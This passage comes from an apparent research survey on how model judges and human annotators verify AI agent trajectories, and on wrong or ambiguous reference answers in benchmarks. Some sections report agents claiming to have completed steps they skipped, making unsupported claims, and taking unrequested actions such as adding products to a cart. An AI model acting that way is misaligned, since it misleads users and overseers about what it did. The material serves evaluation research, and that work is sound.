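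This is consistent with measurements by Andrade and colleagues, who collected thousands of repeated judgements from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On failed web trajectories, a single judgement was correct 48% of the time. Taking the most common of eight judgements changed failure detection from 47% to 48% on the web tasks and from 63% to 62% on the desktop tasks. With long reasoning switched on, voting made no difference on the web tasks and lowered failure detection by two percentage points on the desktop tasks. A panel of different models is not a reliable remedy either, because every model family in the study was biased in the same direction.

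### Self-Grounded Verification

The same models that approve a bad trajectory can often describe a good one. If asked how to buy the cheapest item on a website, they mention sorting by price. Andrade and colleagues built a method on this, called Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), which has two steps:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, without the rest of the trajectory. It writes down in general terms what a successful attempt would involve.
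2. The model receives the full trajectory together with its own description, and judges the trajectory in the light of it.

The order matters because a model that has already read the trajectory tends to describe whatever the agent did as the right way to do the task. For the same reason, the method works less well if the model writes the description and the verdict in a single response.

The table gives the rates over both benchmarks for five of the models, without long reasoning except for GPT-5.

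| Verifier | Failures detected, before → with SGV | Successes accepted, before → with SGV |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 96% → 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% |

Failure detection rose in all 14 configurations, by up to 25 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose by up to 14 points, but 13 of the 14 configurations accepted fewer successful trajectories. Some of these rejections are debatable. If an agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark's script records a success. A verifier using SGV rejects the purchase because the agent never checked the price, and this counts as a verifier error because it disagrees with the script.

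The researchers also used SGV to supervise agents at work. On VisualWebArena, the verifier stepped in whenever the agent declared the task finished, and sent it back with feedback if the work looked incomplete. An ordinary verifier raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 46%, and SGV raised it to 54%. The ordinary verifier used 1.5 times as many tokens as the agent alone, and SGV used 2.2 times as many. SGV sent back correct work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded on most of them, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success into failure. Wrongful rejections do more harm when a developer filters finished trajectories, because the filter discards any correct trajectory that the verifier rejects.

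SGV alone isn't enough on hard questions. At a pass rate of 5%, the calculated precision is 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without SGV, 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with SGV, and 26% for GPT-5 with SGV. These figures assume that the measured rates carry over to harder questions, which may be optimistic.

### The Universal Verifier

The Universal Verifier (Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Browserbase, 2026) also fixes its standard before reading the trajectory, by having a model write a rubric from the task alone. Early versions wrote and scored the rubric in a single step, and the model chose lenient criteria to fit what the agent could do.

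A rubric can also be too harsh. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event on one website and songs by its performers on another. The old rubric also gave points for ticket prices and for links to the event and the songs, none of which the user had asked for. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but without those criteria it scored 5 out of 6, which is above the 0.8 threshold. The rubric must also avoid punishing one mistake several times. In another task, the agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but kept the points for looking up Timberlake's net worth. A separate outcome verdict records that the final answer was wrong.

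Next, the verifier selects evidence by having a model score each screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then keeping the few most relevant per criterion. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, it kept ten. A screenshot that matters for only one criterion is therefore not displaced by those that matter for the others, wherever it appears in the trajectory.

The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first using only the written record of the agent's actions and then adding the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal a claim that the agent made without any basis. A model that has the screenshots from the start may fill in the missing basis itself. Where the screenshots conflict with the agent's claims, the verifier relies on the screenshots. It also checks for side effects that no rubric would cover, such as when an agent puts a product in the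 cart after being asked only to compare shipping costs.

The verifier reports the process score and the outcome verdict separately, so credit for sensible work cannot cause a failed task to be marked as a success.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two established judges on 140 trajectories that in-house experts had labelled. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions. WebJudge receives selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and leaves out the final answer because it may be false. The comparison uses the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of correct trajectories that the verifier rejects, or 1 − TPR. These are the outcome results for each judge with its usual model:

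| Verifier | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The published rates are consistent with a set of 81 successful and 59 failed trajectories. On average, the Universal Verifier wrongly accepted fewer than one of the failures per run, compared with about 27 for WebVoyager's judge. However, the Universal Verifier also wrongly rejected about 26 of the successes, almost a third.

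The FPR of 0.01 is probably an underestimate. The team measured it on the same 140 trajectories they used to develop the verifier over 32 rounds of experiments. The sample is also small. Even a verifier that accepts none of 59 failures could have a true FPR of up to about 0.05. On 106 other trajectories, labelled by outside annotators, the measured FPR was 0.08. These differences greatly affect precision on hard questions. At a pass rate of 5%, precision is 78% with an FPR of 0.01, 42% with 0.05 and 31% with 0.08.

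### What a stronger model changes

The Universal Verifier ran on a newer model than the other two judges, so some of its advantage could come from the model. To help separate the effect of the model from that of the design, Rosset and colleagues also ran the other judges on GPT-5.2 and the Universal Verifier on the older models.

| Design | Model | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 |
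| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

With GPT-5.2, the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge falls from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false negative rate rises from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge's rates change in the same way. With the stronger model, the judges reject more correct trajectories as well as more flawed ones, so only part of the change comes from telling the two apart better. WebVoyager's judge also agrees more with the human labels, but its kappa rises only from 0.31 to 0.43, still well below the Universal Verifier's 0.64.

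The better design lowers both error rates whichever model runs it. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage is architectural, and the table supports this when the verifiers run on the same model. But the design is not sufficient on its own, since the Universal Verifier still accepts more than a third of the failures when it runs on GPT-4o. An FPR near zero required both the design and a strict model, so a developer who runs the same code on a cheaper model should expect it to perform very differently.

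### Which errors model judges miss

An overall error rate does not show which kinds of mistakes verifiers miss. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in the work of research agents and tested whether model judges noticed them. They had a language model insert one error of a chosen type into an existing trajectory or report, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the edited version contained the error and the original did not. The benchmark, REFLECT, has 140 errors in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in final reports.

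A judge scores the clean version and the corrupted version separately, and succeeds only if the clean one gets the higher score. The table shows how often six of the 14 judges succeeded.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
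| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

Across all 14 judges, the best results in the three columns are 45.7%, 54.5% and 47.5%, and no judge leads in all three. Claude Opus 4.7 is among the best on tool use and poor on reasoning, so a developer cannot choose a judge by a single average.

These percentages measure whether one local mistake makes any difference to a judge's score, and for most judges it usually makes none. They are not failure-detection rates in the sense used so far, because a planted error may leave the final answer correct and a tie counts as a miss. A judge that gives both versions four out of five fails the item without preferring the corrupted one.

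In tool use, the strongest judges detected structural errors far more often than errors in how the agent used its evidence. GPT-5.4 detected 91% of structural errors, but only 55% of faithfulness errors and 37% of groundedness errors, which both concern the link between the agent's claims and its sources. The published percentages imply that the first figure rests on only 11 items; the other two rest on 67 and 54. This weakness is serious for search questions. When Wan and colleagues classified 555 errors in failed research trajectories, the largest group concerned finding sources, including consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches.

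Judges did much better when they examined one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. This supports the view that judges miss errors in long records that they could otherwise recognise, and it is consistent with the Universal Verifier's practice of selecting evidence for each criterion. However, Wang and colleagues found that judges noticed shallow reflection and drift from the topic more easily when they read the whole record, because no single step looks wrong. A verifier therefore probably needs to examine both individual steps and the whole record.

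The audit of industrial agents by Badave and colleagues also found that errors spread over several steps are the hardest to catch. The researchers collected 225 trajectories from six model configurations on 42 tasks, and a human reviewer and a model judge each marked the agents' unsupported claims and actions. The judge found 82% of the cases where an agent skipped a required step or claimed to have completed it, and 77% of the false facts. It found only 4 of 21 cases where a conclusion did not follow from its premises, and 3 of 17 where the agent referred to something that had never appeared in the record. Catching the last kind of error requires checking a statement against everything that came before it.

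This judge erred by wrongly rejecting trajectories more often than by wrongly approving them. It raised false alarms on 36 of the 71 trajectories that the reviewers considered clean, and missed 12 of the 153 in which they found a fault. A plausible explanation is that its instructions told it to act as a critical reviewer, listed five kinds of fault to look for and included the expected answer, whereas the verifiers in the study of agreement bias had to decide whether the agent had succeeded, though the two studies differ in many other ways. The result does show that agreement bias is not a fixed property of model judges, and that a prompt that asks for faults can produce the opposite error.

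### Right answers reached by flawed steps

The reviewers in the industrial audit found trajectories especially difficult when the agent begins with sound reasoning, then partway through uses an inappropriate tool that happens to lead to the correct outcome. Badave and colleagues do not count these cases.

Their data give only an indirect idea of how common such luck is. The published rates are consistent with an unsupported claim or action in 1 of the 43 trajectories that the benchmark recorded as completing the task, and in 153 of the 170 that it recorded as not completing it. On this evidence, agents that invent things rarely complete the task. But the judge was instructed not to count choosing an available but unsuitable tool as a fault, so many of the lucky cases may be missing from these numbers.

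A verifier that compares only the final answer with a reference cannot detect a flawed trajectory that ends in the right answer, however good the reference is. It will accept both the agent that guessed Edda Marholm's place of death from where she was buried and the agent that found her death certificate. Accepting both may be reasonable for scoring a benchmark, since the user gets the right answer either way. It is riskier if the label is used to mark trajectories as good examples to imitate. For example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest item may succeed by buying the first search result, but the same method will fail on a website where the first result isn't the cheapest.

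Rejecting every irregular route would also be a mistake. If an agent finds that the website named in the task is down and reports the correct information from another reliable source, Rosset and colleagues count this as a success. A verifier should judge whether the evidence the agent gathered supports its answer, even if the route was unexpected. It can test this by checking whether the same steps would have exposed a wrong answer. For example, the agent that read only about the burial would have answered Marholm even if she had died elsewhere.

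## Errors and ambiguities in the questions and reference answers

When a language model writes a question, the reference answer may be wrong or only one of several correct answers. If developers keep only the hardest questions, a larger share of the remaining questions will have these faults.

### How a model builds a hard question

WebSailor, a method from the Chinese company Alibaba for training search agents, generates its own questions. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, describe the process in four steps:

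1. The pipeline takes an obscure entry from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and simulates web browsing to collect text about it. From this text it extracts related people, places and things, and the relations between them. These become the points and links of a graph.
2. It repeatedly picks a point at random and looks for something new to connect to it, so that the graph grows into a dense web instead of a single chain.
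3. It selects a small part of the graph and writes a question and an answer from it.
4. It blurs the details. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name shrinks to an initial, and a market share becomes "less than 1%".

The results can be very hard. OpenAI's o3 model needed up to 40 tool calls to answer some of them.

Suppose the invented question about Edda Marholm came from such a pipeline. In the first step, the pipeline might confuse two people named Edda Marholm and give one the other's pharmacy diploma. The question would then have no correct answer, or a different one. Blurring "the 1976 prize" into "a prize in the 1970s" admits winners from nine other years, one of whom may also meet the other conditions. Some conditions are underspecified. For example, a town on a river may or may not count as a port, and a novelist's country of birth is unclear if the border has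 since moved. If the question had asked who owns her publisher, the stored answer would become wrong when someone else bought the company.

Adding conditions to a question rules out rival answers, but each new condition may itself be false. If a question has five conditions and each is correct 97% of the time, independently of the others, about 14% of such questions contain at least one false condition.

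Both sample questions that Li and colleagues print illustrate these problems. One asks for a scientific record of past environmental conditions that ends in the year a certain hymn writer died, "around the mid-5th century". The reference answer is a tree-ring chronology covering the years 300 to 450, but any other such record ending in the same year would fit equally well. The other question asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, with a melody by someone who trained in western Colombia. The reference answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. This looks like an error in the reference answer, although it could be a mistake made in preparing the paper.

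The researchers checked difficulty by hand and found that people could not solve such questions within about two hours. This shows that the questions are hard, but failed attempts don't confirm the stored answers. When preparing training data, the researchers also keep only trajectories that reach the stored answer, use more than five tool calls and stay within 32,000 tokens. This filter offers some protection against errors, because few trajectories will reach a stored answer that doesn't follow from the question. But neither check tests whether the stored answer is the only valid one, and the filter discards any trajectory that finds a different valid answer.

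### How often one added step goes wrong

Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *No Shortcuts to Culture*, measured how often a model makes a question faulty by adding one step. They began with 1,847 questions about customs in particular Indonesian provinces, from a dataset developed with native Indonesians. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced each province's name with a clue, such as a dance that only its people perform, so the solver must identify the province first. With six types of clue and two languages, this produced 22,164 questions.

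The researchers read a random sample of 3,000 questions. They found no real problem in 57.07% and slightly unnatural wording in another 8.07%. In 8.67%, the clue could fit several provinces. The remaining 26.20% had significant faults: they contained a false statement, gave away the answer or made no sense. Adding one step to questions that people had curated therefore made about 35% of them unacceptable by the researchers' standard. WebSailor's questions combine more links, but a different process writes them, so this rate may not apply to them.

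Clues based on rankings had significant faults most often, in 68.0% of cases. One ranked South Kalimantan third among the provinces of Kalimantan by area of wet-rice cultivation, but data from 2024 put it second for agricultural land. Rankings can also become false later, so the instructions to Claude required a year for any population figure. Clues that combine two conditions, such as active volcanoes and a particular temple, had significant faults in 46.8% of cases.

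Two native speakers then judged the sample again, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for geographical clues, 0.42 for rankings and 0.35 for combined conditions. They agreed least on the two types of question where the model made the most serious mistakes.

The 22,164 questions were too many for people to read, so three models judged them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had written them. Compared with the human labels, the model judge had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.82, so people rejected about 22% of the questions it accepted. If 65% of the questions were acceptable, as in the first reading, the judge would have accepted about 43% of the unacceptable ones.

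The researchers made the filter stricter by rejecting a question if any of the three models flagged a significant fault. After further automatic checks, translation and manual revision of unnatural wording, the dataset had 15,590 questions. Native speakers who answered the final questions identified the intended province 95.1% of the time, which suggests that most of the remaining clues point to one province.

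### Finding second valid answers

Because the dataset has only 11 provinces, a reader can check whether a clue fits more than one. Most questions have far too many possible answers to check this way. *A²SEARCH* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for alternatives among the answers that agents give.

They took 49,938 questions from three existing datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, while Natural Questions contains simpler ones. The datasets date from 2019 to 2022, so the results do not directly measure questions written by current language models. The method has four steps:

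1. Five search agents each attempt every question 16 times, using a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. This produces about 3.99 million trajectories.
2. A model removes every trajectory whose answer means the same as the reference. If an agent never gives the reference answer to a question in its 16 attempts, the method discards all 16, on the grounds that the agent can't solve the question. It then keeps one trajectory for each distinct answer, which leaves 208,829.
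3. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini) each judge whether the evidence in the trajectory supports its answer fully, partially or not at all. An answer passes if at least three of them choose full support.
4. Another model merges answers that differ only in form, such as "five" and "5".

The search found at least one alternative answer for 19.0% of the questions. The share was 27.6% for MuSiQue, 19.3% for Natural Questions and 7.2% for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

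One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, has released music on labels owned by Warner and by Sony, but the reference lists only Warner. Another question asks which country a German prince's mother came from. The reference is Germany, but she came from Württemberg, which later became part of Germany. A third asks where a woman's husband died, and the two answers are Constantinople and a palace in Constantinople. These two answers don't conflict, so the 19.0% includes differences in detail as well as conflicting answers.

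Requiring more votes in the third step makes the accepted answers more reliable but leaves fewer of them. To measure this, two of the researchers judged 100 accepted answers at each threshold. The last column of the table shows the number of trajectories multiplied by the share of answers that the two researchers agreed were valid.

| Votes required | Trajectories kept | Share of the 208,829 | Human agreement | Implied valid trajectories |
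|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 27.3% | 64% | 36,500 |
| 2 | 36,096 | 17.3% | 79% | 28,500 |
| 3 | 19,529 | 9.4% | 96% | 18,700 |
| 4 | 9,655 | 4.6% | 99% | 9,600 |

Zhang and colleagues required three votes. Requiring a fourth would remove about 700 invalid trajectories but also about 9,200 valid ones. With samples of only 100, the difference between 96% and 99% could be due to chance. The three-vote rule already loses about half of the valid trajectories that a single vote would keep, so the true share of questions with alternative answers is probably above 19.0%.

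The method is much less suited to finding wrong references. For 13.2% of the questions, none of the 80 attempts matched the reference, and the second step discards all of these attempts. Questions with wrong references are especially likely to be in this group. If a question passes this step, its original reference remains an accepted answer even if it is wrong.

The researchers used the longer lists of answers to train agents that can give several answers to one question. The reward depends on a score called AnsF1:

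$$\text{AnsF1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the agent's answers that are on the list and $R$ is the share of the list that the agent found. If at least one answer matches, the reward is $1 - 0.4(1 - \text{AnsF1})$. An agent that answers only "Sony" to the question about the record label has a $P$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0.5, so its AnsF1 is 0.67 and its reward is 0.87. If the list contained only Warner, the same answer would receive 0.1, the reward for a correctly formatted answer that matches nothing.

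On four multi-hop benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 48.4% AnsF1, compared with 44.4% for an agent trained on the same questions with only the original references. Some of the gain may come from being allowed to give more than one answer, although AnsF1 penalizes every extra answer that doesn't match.

### Filtering out questions with missing links

Some questions have a link missing from their evidence, which is a different fault from having a second valid answer. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) filters out these questions before training a verifier. The verifier checks each step of an agent's reasoning against a set of passages, so it needs training questions whose answers follow from the passages.

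A language model reads the passages that the dataset lists as evidence and breaks them into triples of two things and the relation between them. One triple for the invented question would be (Edda Marholm, trained as, pharmacist). The model rereads the passages up to twice to find triples it missed, merges different names for the same thing, and looks for a path of triples that leads to the stored answer. If it finds none, the question counts as unverifiable and is left out.

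The share of questions the filter flagged ranged from 2.6% in HotpotQA's training set to 14.2% in MuSiQue's validation set. Not all of these are errors. The model may have failed to extract a relation that the passages contain, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can mislabel questions. A complete path also doesn't show that the answer is unique. For example, a path from Rodney Crowell to Warner doesn't rule out another that leads to Sony.

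To test whether filtering matters, the researchers trained one verifier on about 11,500 examples from questions that had passed the filter, and another on the same examples plus 5,300 from flagged questions. Each verifier then checked every step of five models' work on 3,000 questions and suggested corrections. Adding the examples from flagged questions lowered average accuracy on this test from 85.6% to 83.0%, and all five models did worse. But the test questions had all passed the same filter, which may favour the verifier trained only on questions that had passed.

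### Why selecting hard questions concentrates faults

Developers want questions that their agents can't yet answer, so they usually run the agents and keep the questions they fail. An agent can fail because the question is hard or because the reference answer is wrong, and the record of failures looks the same in both cases.

Suppose 5% of the reference answers in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, and models' answers never match them. The models then fail all 50 of those questions. Suppose they also fail 10% of the other 950, which is 95 questions. If the developer keeps only the 145 failed questions, about 34% of them have wrong reference answers.

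In general, if a share $e$ of the references is wrong and models solve a share $s$ of the sound questions, then

$$\text{share faulty among failed questions} = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

| References wrong at the start | Models solve 50% of sound questions | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 15% | 26% | 64% | 95% |

As models improve, they solve more of the sound questions, so faulty questions make up a larger share of those left unsolved. This problem is separate from the loss of precision that low pass rates cause, which happens even when every reference answer is right.

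The calculation assumes that models fail every faulty question. But a model may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the question, and so match the wrong reference answer. If this happened on a fifth of the faulty questions, faulty questions would make up about 30% of the failures instead of 34%. The ten questions with matching answers would be counted as solved, with nothing to indicate that they were faulty.

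Some training methods partly avoid this selection. Li and colleagues describe one, DAPO, that skips questions on which an agent's attempts all succeed or all fail. This removes most questions whose reference answers are unreachable, but also the hardest questions that have no errors. It keeps questions with two valid answers, because some attempts will match the reference and others will find the alternative.

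### Evidence from images and expert-written questions

Two studies show the effect on other kinds of data. The first, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), uses the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs with labels for the objects in them. People have relabelled the dataset twice since its release, which makes it possible to count how many of the images that classifiers fail on had a wrong label.

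According to the main relabelling, 11.1% of all the images had a wrong label. The share was 28% among images that one common classifier got wrong. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label (69% according to the other relabelling). Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object, which is what someone looking for hard images would want.

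Guo's percentages imply that none of the 66 classifiers reproduced the label for about 21% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled items can therefore dominate a set selected for model failure even when models reproduce most of the wrong labels, as long as the models rarely fail on correctly labelled items.

Ambiguity is also more common among the questions that models fail. Guo examined 50,000 questions about pictures from VQA v2, a dataset with ten human answers to each question, and counted an official answer as disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of the whole sample and 66% of the questions that all six models failed. Marking against a single official answer is unreliable when that answer is disputed, although a dispute doesn't prove the answer wrong.

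Some released benchmarks do not show this concentration. ImageNet-A consists of images that a classifier got wrong, from which people chose clear pictures of single objects. One annotator checked a sample of 200, found 60 too unclear to judge, and found wrong labels on 10% of the rest, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. AdVQA, a set of picture questions that had fooled models, had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2 (10.5% against 19.2%). AdVQA excludes questions that annotators considered invalid, and Guo suggests this as the reason, though only after seeing the result. Human checks after selection may therefore undo much of the concentration.

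The second study, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. Guo lists this exam among the benchmarks that kept only questions all current models failed. Specialists checked each question, its answer and its explanation, and several models each attempted the question eight times. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The specialists revised another 1,143, and 689 remained uncertain, for reasons such as disagreement among experts or an answer that depended on an unusual assumption. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the explanation, so the share with wrong answers is lower than these numbers might suggest.

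Most of the faulty reference answers were simply incorrect. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements and asked where the damage was. The reference answer was the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, but the nerve's nuclei are in the midbrain.

Zhai and colleagues then compared models' accuracy on the original and revised versions of the questions whose text or answer they had changed. The full-set columns cover the whole benchmark with and without these revisions.

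| Model | Changed questions, before → after | Full set, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% → 48.9% | 40.4% → 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 33.4% → 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 39.0% → 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 24.9% → 36.4% |

Before the revision, these models did far worse on the faulty questions than on the benchmark as a whole. Afterwards, they did better on those questions than on the whole benchmark, some slightly and others clearly. The selection calculation predicts this pattern if many of the questions looked hard only because they were faulty. The gains may be somewhat too large, however, because the specialists could see repairs that models had proposed, which may have moved some of the new answers closer to what models tend to say.

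Zhai and colleagues treat failure by several strong models as a reason for experts to re-examine a question, but they do not take agreement among models as proof that an answer is right.

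## Why human annotators miss errors and disagree

Many of the error rates given so far come from comparing a verifier's verdicts with human labels, which also contain mistakes. If an annotator passes a failed trajectory, the comparison counts a verifier's correct rejection as an error and a mistaken acceptance as correct. How far to trust the measured rates therefore depends on how often annotators make mistakes, and why.

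### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose four annotators judge the trajectory that ends in "Tove Lindqvar", the wrong answer in the invented example. Suppose also that her obituary names the hospital where she died but not the country. Ana recognizes the hospital as a foreign one and fails the trajectory. Ben skims the obituary and passes the trajectory through oversight. Chloe reads every word of the obituary but has never heard of the hospital, so she passes the trajectory for lack of knowledge. Dev skips the obituary and passes the trajectory based on different evidence, an encyclopedia that wrongly says Lindqvar died in her home town.

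Annotators can disagree because they have read different documents or have different background knowledge, but also because they have different standards of success. In the NeurIPS 2025 example from Rosset and colleagues, two annotators can agree on every fact about the venues and still disagree about an answer that leaves out Mexico City, because one imagines a user who is curious about the host city and the other imagines a user whose own talk might be in Mexico City. The same kind of disagreement arises when a user asks for a table through the booking site Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable.

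Annotators often have different evidence when there is a lot of material. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), annotators checked 560 claims from a language model's answers to questions about the news. Four annotators could read the nine or ten articles linked to each claim, and one of the researchers could read all 1,479 articles. The linked articles were enough to settle 87% of the claims, but the other 13%, about 73 claims, required further articles. An annotator with only the linked articles could reasonably call such a claim unsupported and disagree with a colleague who found support for it in the full set.

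Evidence also changes over time. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) discusses a claim that an older dataset labels as true: ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. An early study supports that label, but newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. They also count a wider range of conditions, so the dispute is partly about what the claim means.

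The cause of a disagreement determines what would resolve it. A second reading can fix an oversight, and a specialist can supply missing knowledge. Annotators who consulted different sources can share them. None of these steps helps when annotators apply different standards, because the item is ambiguous until somebody decides which standard applies. An agreement statistic such as kappa does not distinguish between these four causes.

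### What unaided experts miss

Huang and colleagues tested how well experts check claims in their own fields without help from a model. The claims came from deep research reports, which are long, heavily cited texts that an agent writes after searching the literature. Annotators had to check each sentence against the wider literature, and a sentence counted as supported only if every part of it was supported.

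The researchers recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author publication in the area they would be checking. The students proposed six research questions, received reports on those questions from three AI systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. Their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

About a quarter of the items were claims with known answers, which served as the test. The researchers made most of these by taking a real sentence from a report and introducing an error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualification. This takes little expertise, because whoever adds the error only has to confirm that the new sentence is wrong. The rest were narrow statements that their cited source clearly supported.

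The experts labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they reported high confidence in their labels. The researchers conclude that one-off expert labels are unreliable for this kind of work.

The experts' 60.8% accuracy mostly reflects how many errors they missed, because 120 of the 143 test claims contained planted errors and the other 23 were supported. An annotator who called every claim unsupported without reading any would have scored 84%. The result therefore doesn't show that experts get 39% of ordinary claims wrong.

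The published numbers imply that the experts missed between 28% and 47% of the 120 planted errors. They labelled 87 claims correctly and 56 incorrectly. If they recognized all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the planted errors and missed 47%. If they recognized none of the 23, they caught 87 and missed 28%. The true share is probably closer to 47%, because the supported claims were chosen to be easy to confirm.

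The same experts would be much more accurate on a more ordinary mix of claims. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. If the experts recognized every supported claim and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, they would be right about 87% of the time on that mix. But out of 1,000 claims, they would label 856 as supported, and 126 of those labels (15%) would be wrong. These estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones. The 27% is probably higher than the share in a typical report, because the researchers deliberately sampled claims that a model had flagged as doubtful.

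Most of the 56 wrong labels were probably mistakes rather than differences of standard. About a month after the labelling, the researchers showed the experts the test claims and explained how the claims had been made, and the experts confirmed the intended label in 99.3% of cases. People more easily recognise an error once somebody has pointed it out, so this check is not fully independent. But such a high figure would be hard to explain if many of the claims had been open to debate.

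Lack of time and narrow expertise are the likelier causes. Experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds of checking. In their own trials, the researchers found that one difficult claim could take hours. They also noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning worked more slowly and made more mistakes on a report about retrieval, a neighbouring topic. These observations come from a pilot without published error rates, but they suggest that a doctorate in roughly the right subject is not enough.

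### The reading load of search trajectories

Failed search trajectories also take a long time to read. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 of them from eight models. The average one has 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, about three quarters of which are search results and web pages. Reading a trajectory of that length would take over three hours at 250 words per minute, using the common estimate of three words to four tokens. The whole set would take about 4,000 hours, or 1,000 for each of the four annotators.

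To make this manageable, the team had a language model propose where the decisive error might be and give reasons. An annotator then confirmed, corrected or discarded the proposals. Each trajectory had only one annotator.

This is a sensible way to save time, but with only one annotator per trajectory, there is no measure of agreement. The annotators also saw the model's proposals before making their own judgement, so nobody can tell how often they would otherwise have chosen a different step. The tendency to stay close to a suggestion already seen is called *anchoring*.

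### Labels before and after the verifier's verdict

This influence is visible in the labels that Rosset and colleagues collected before and after showing annotators the Universal Verifier's verdict. Two outside annotators judged each of 106 web trajectories, and a third broke ties. In the first stage, the annotators already had the verifier's criteria but no scores.

Thirty-four outcome judgements (16.6% of the total) changed, 31 of them from success to failure. All but one moved towards the verifier's verdict. The counts in the table below follow from the published rates.

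| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories the annotators labelled successes (of 106) | 29 | 17 |
| Of these, accepted by the verifier | 11 | 11 |
| Of these, rejected by the verifier | 18 | 6 |
| Kappa between annotators and verifier | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa between the two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The agent's success rate, as judged by the annotators, fell from 27% to 16% on the same trajectories.

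For this set of trajectories, the verifier agrees with people clearly less than they agree with each other when the annotators haven't yet seen its verdict. An appendix to the paper by Rosset and colleagues gives a kappa of 0.39 between verifier and annotators on these first-stage labels, against 0.57 between annotators. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the two levels of agreement are about the same, and their main results give a kappa of 0.58 between verifier and annotators, against 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. But the 0.58 uses the second-stage labels, which the annotators gave after seeing the verdict. Even the 0.39 may be slightly too high, because the annotators were already working from the verifier's own criteria.

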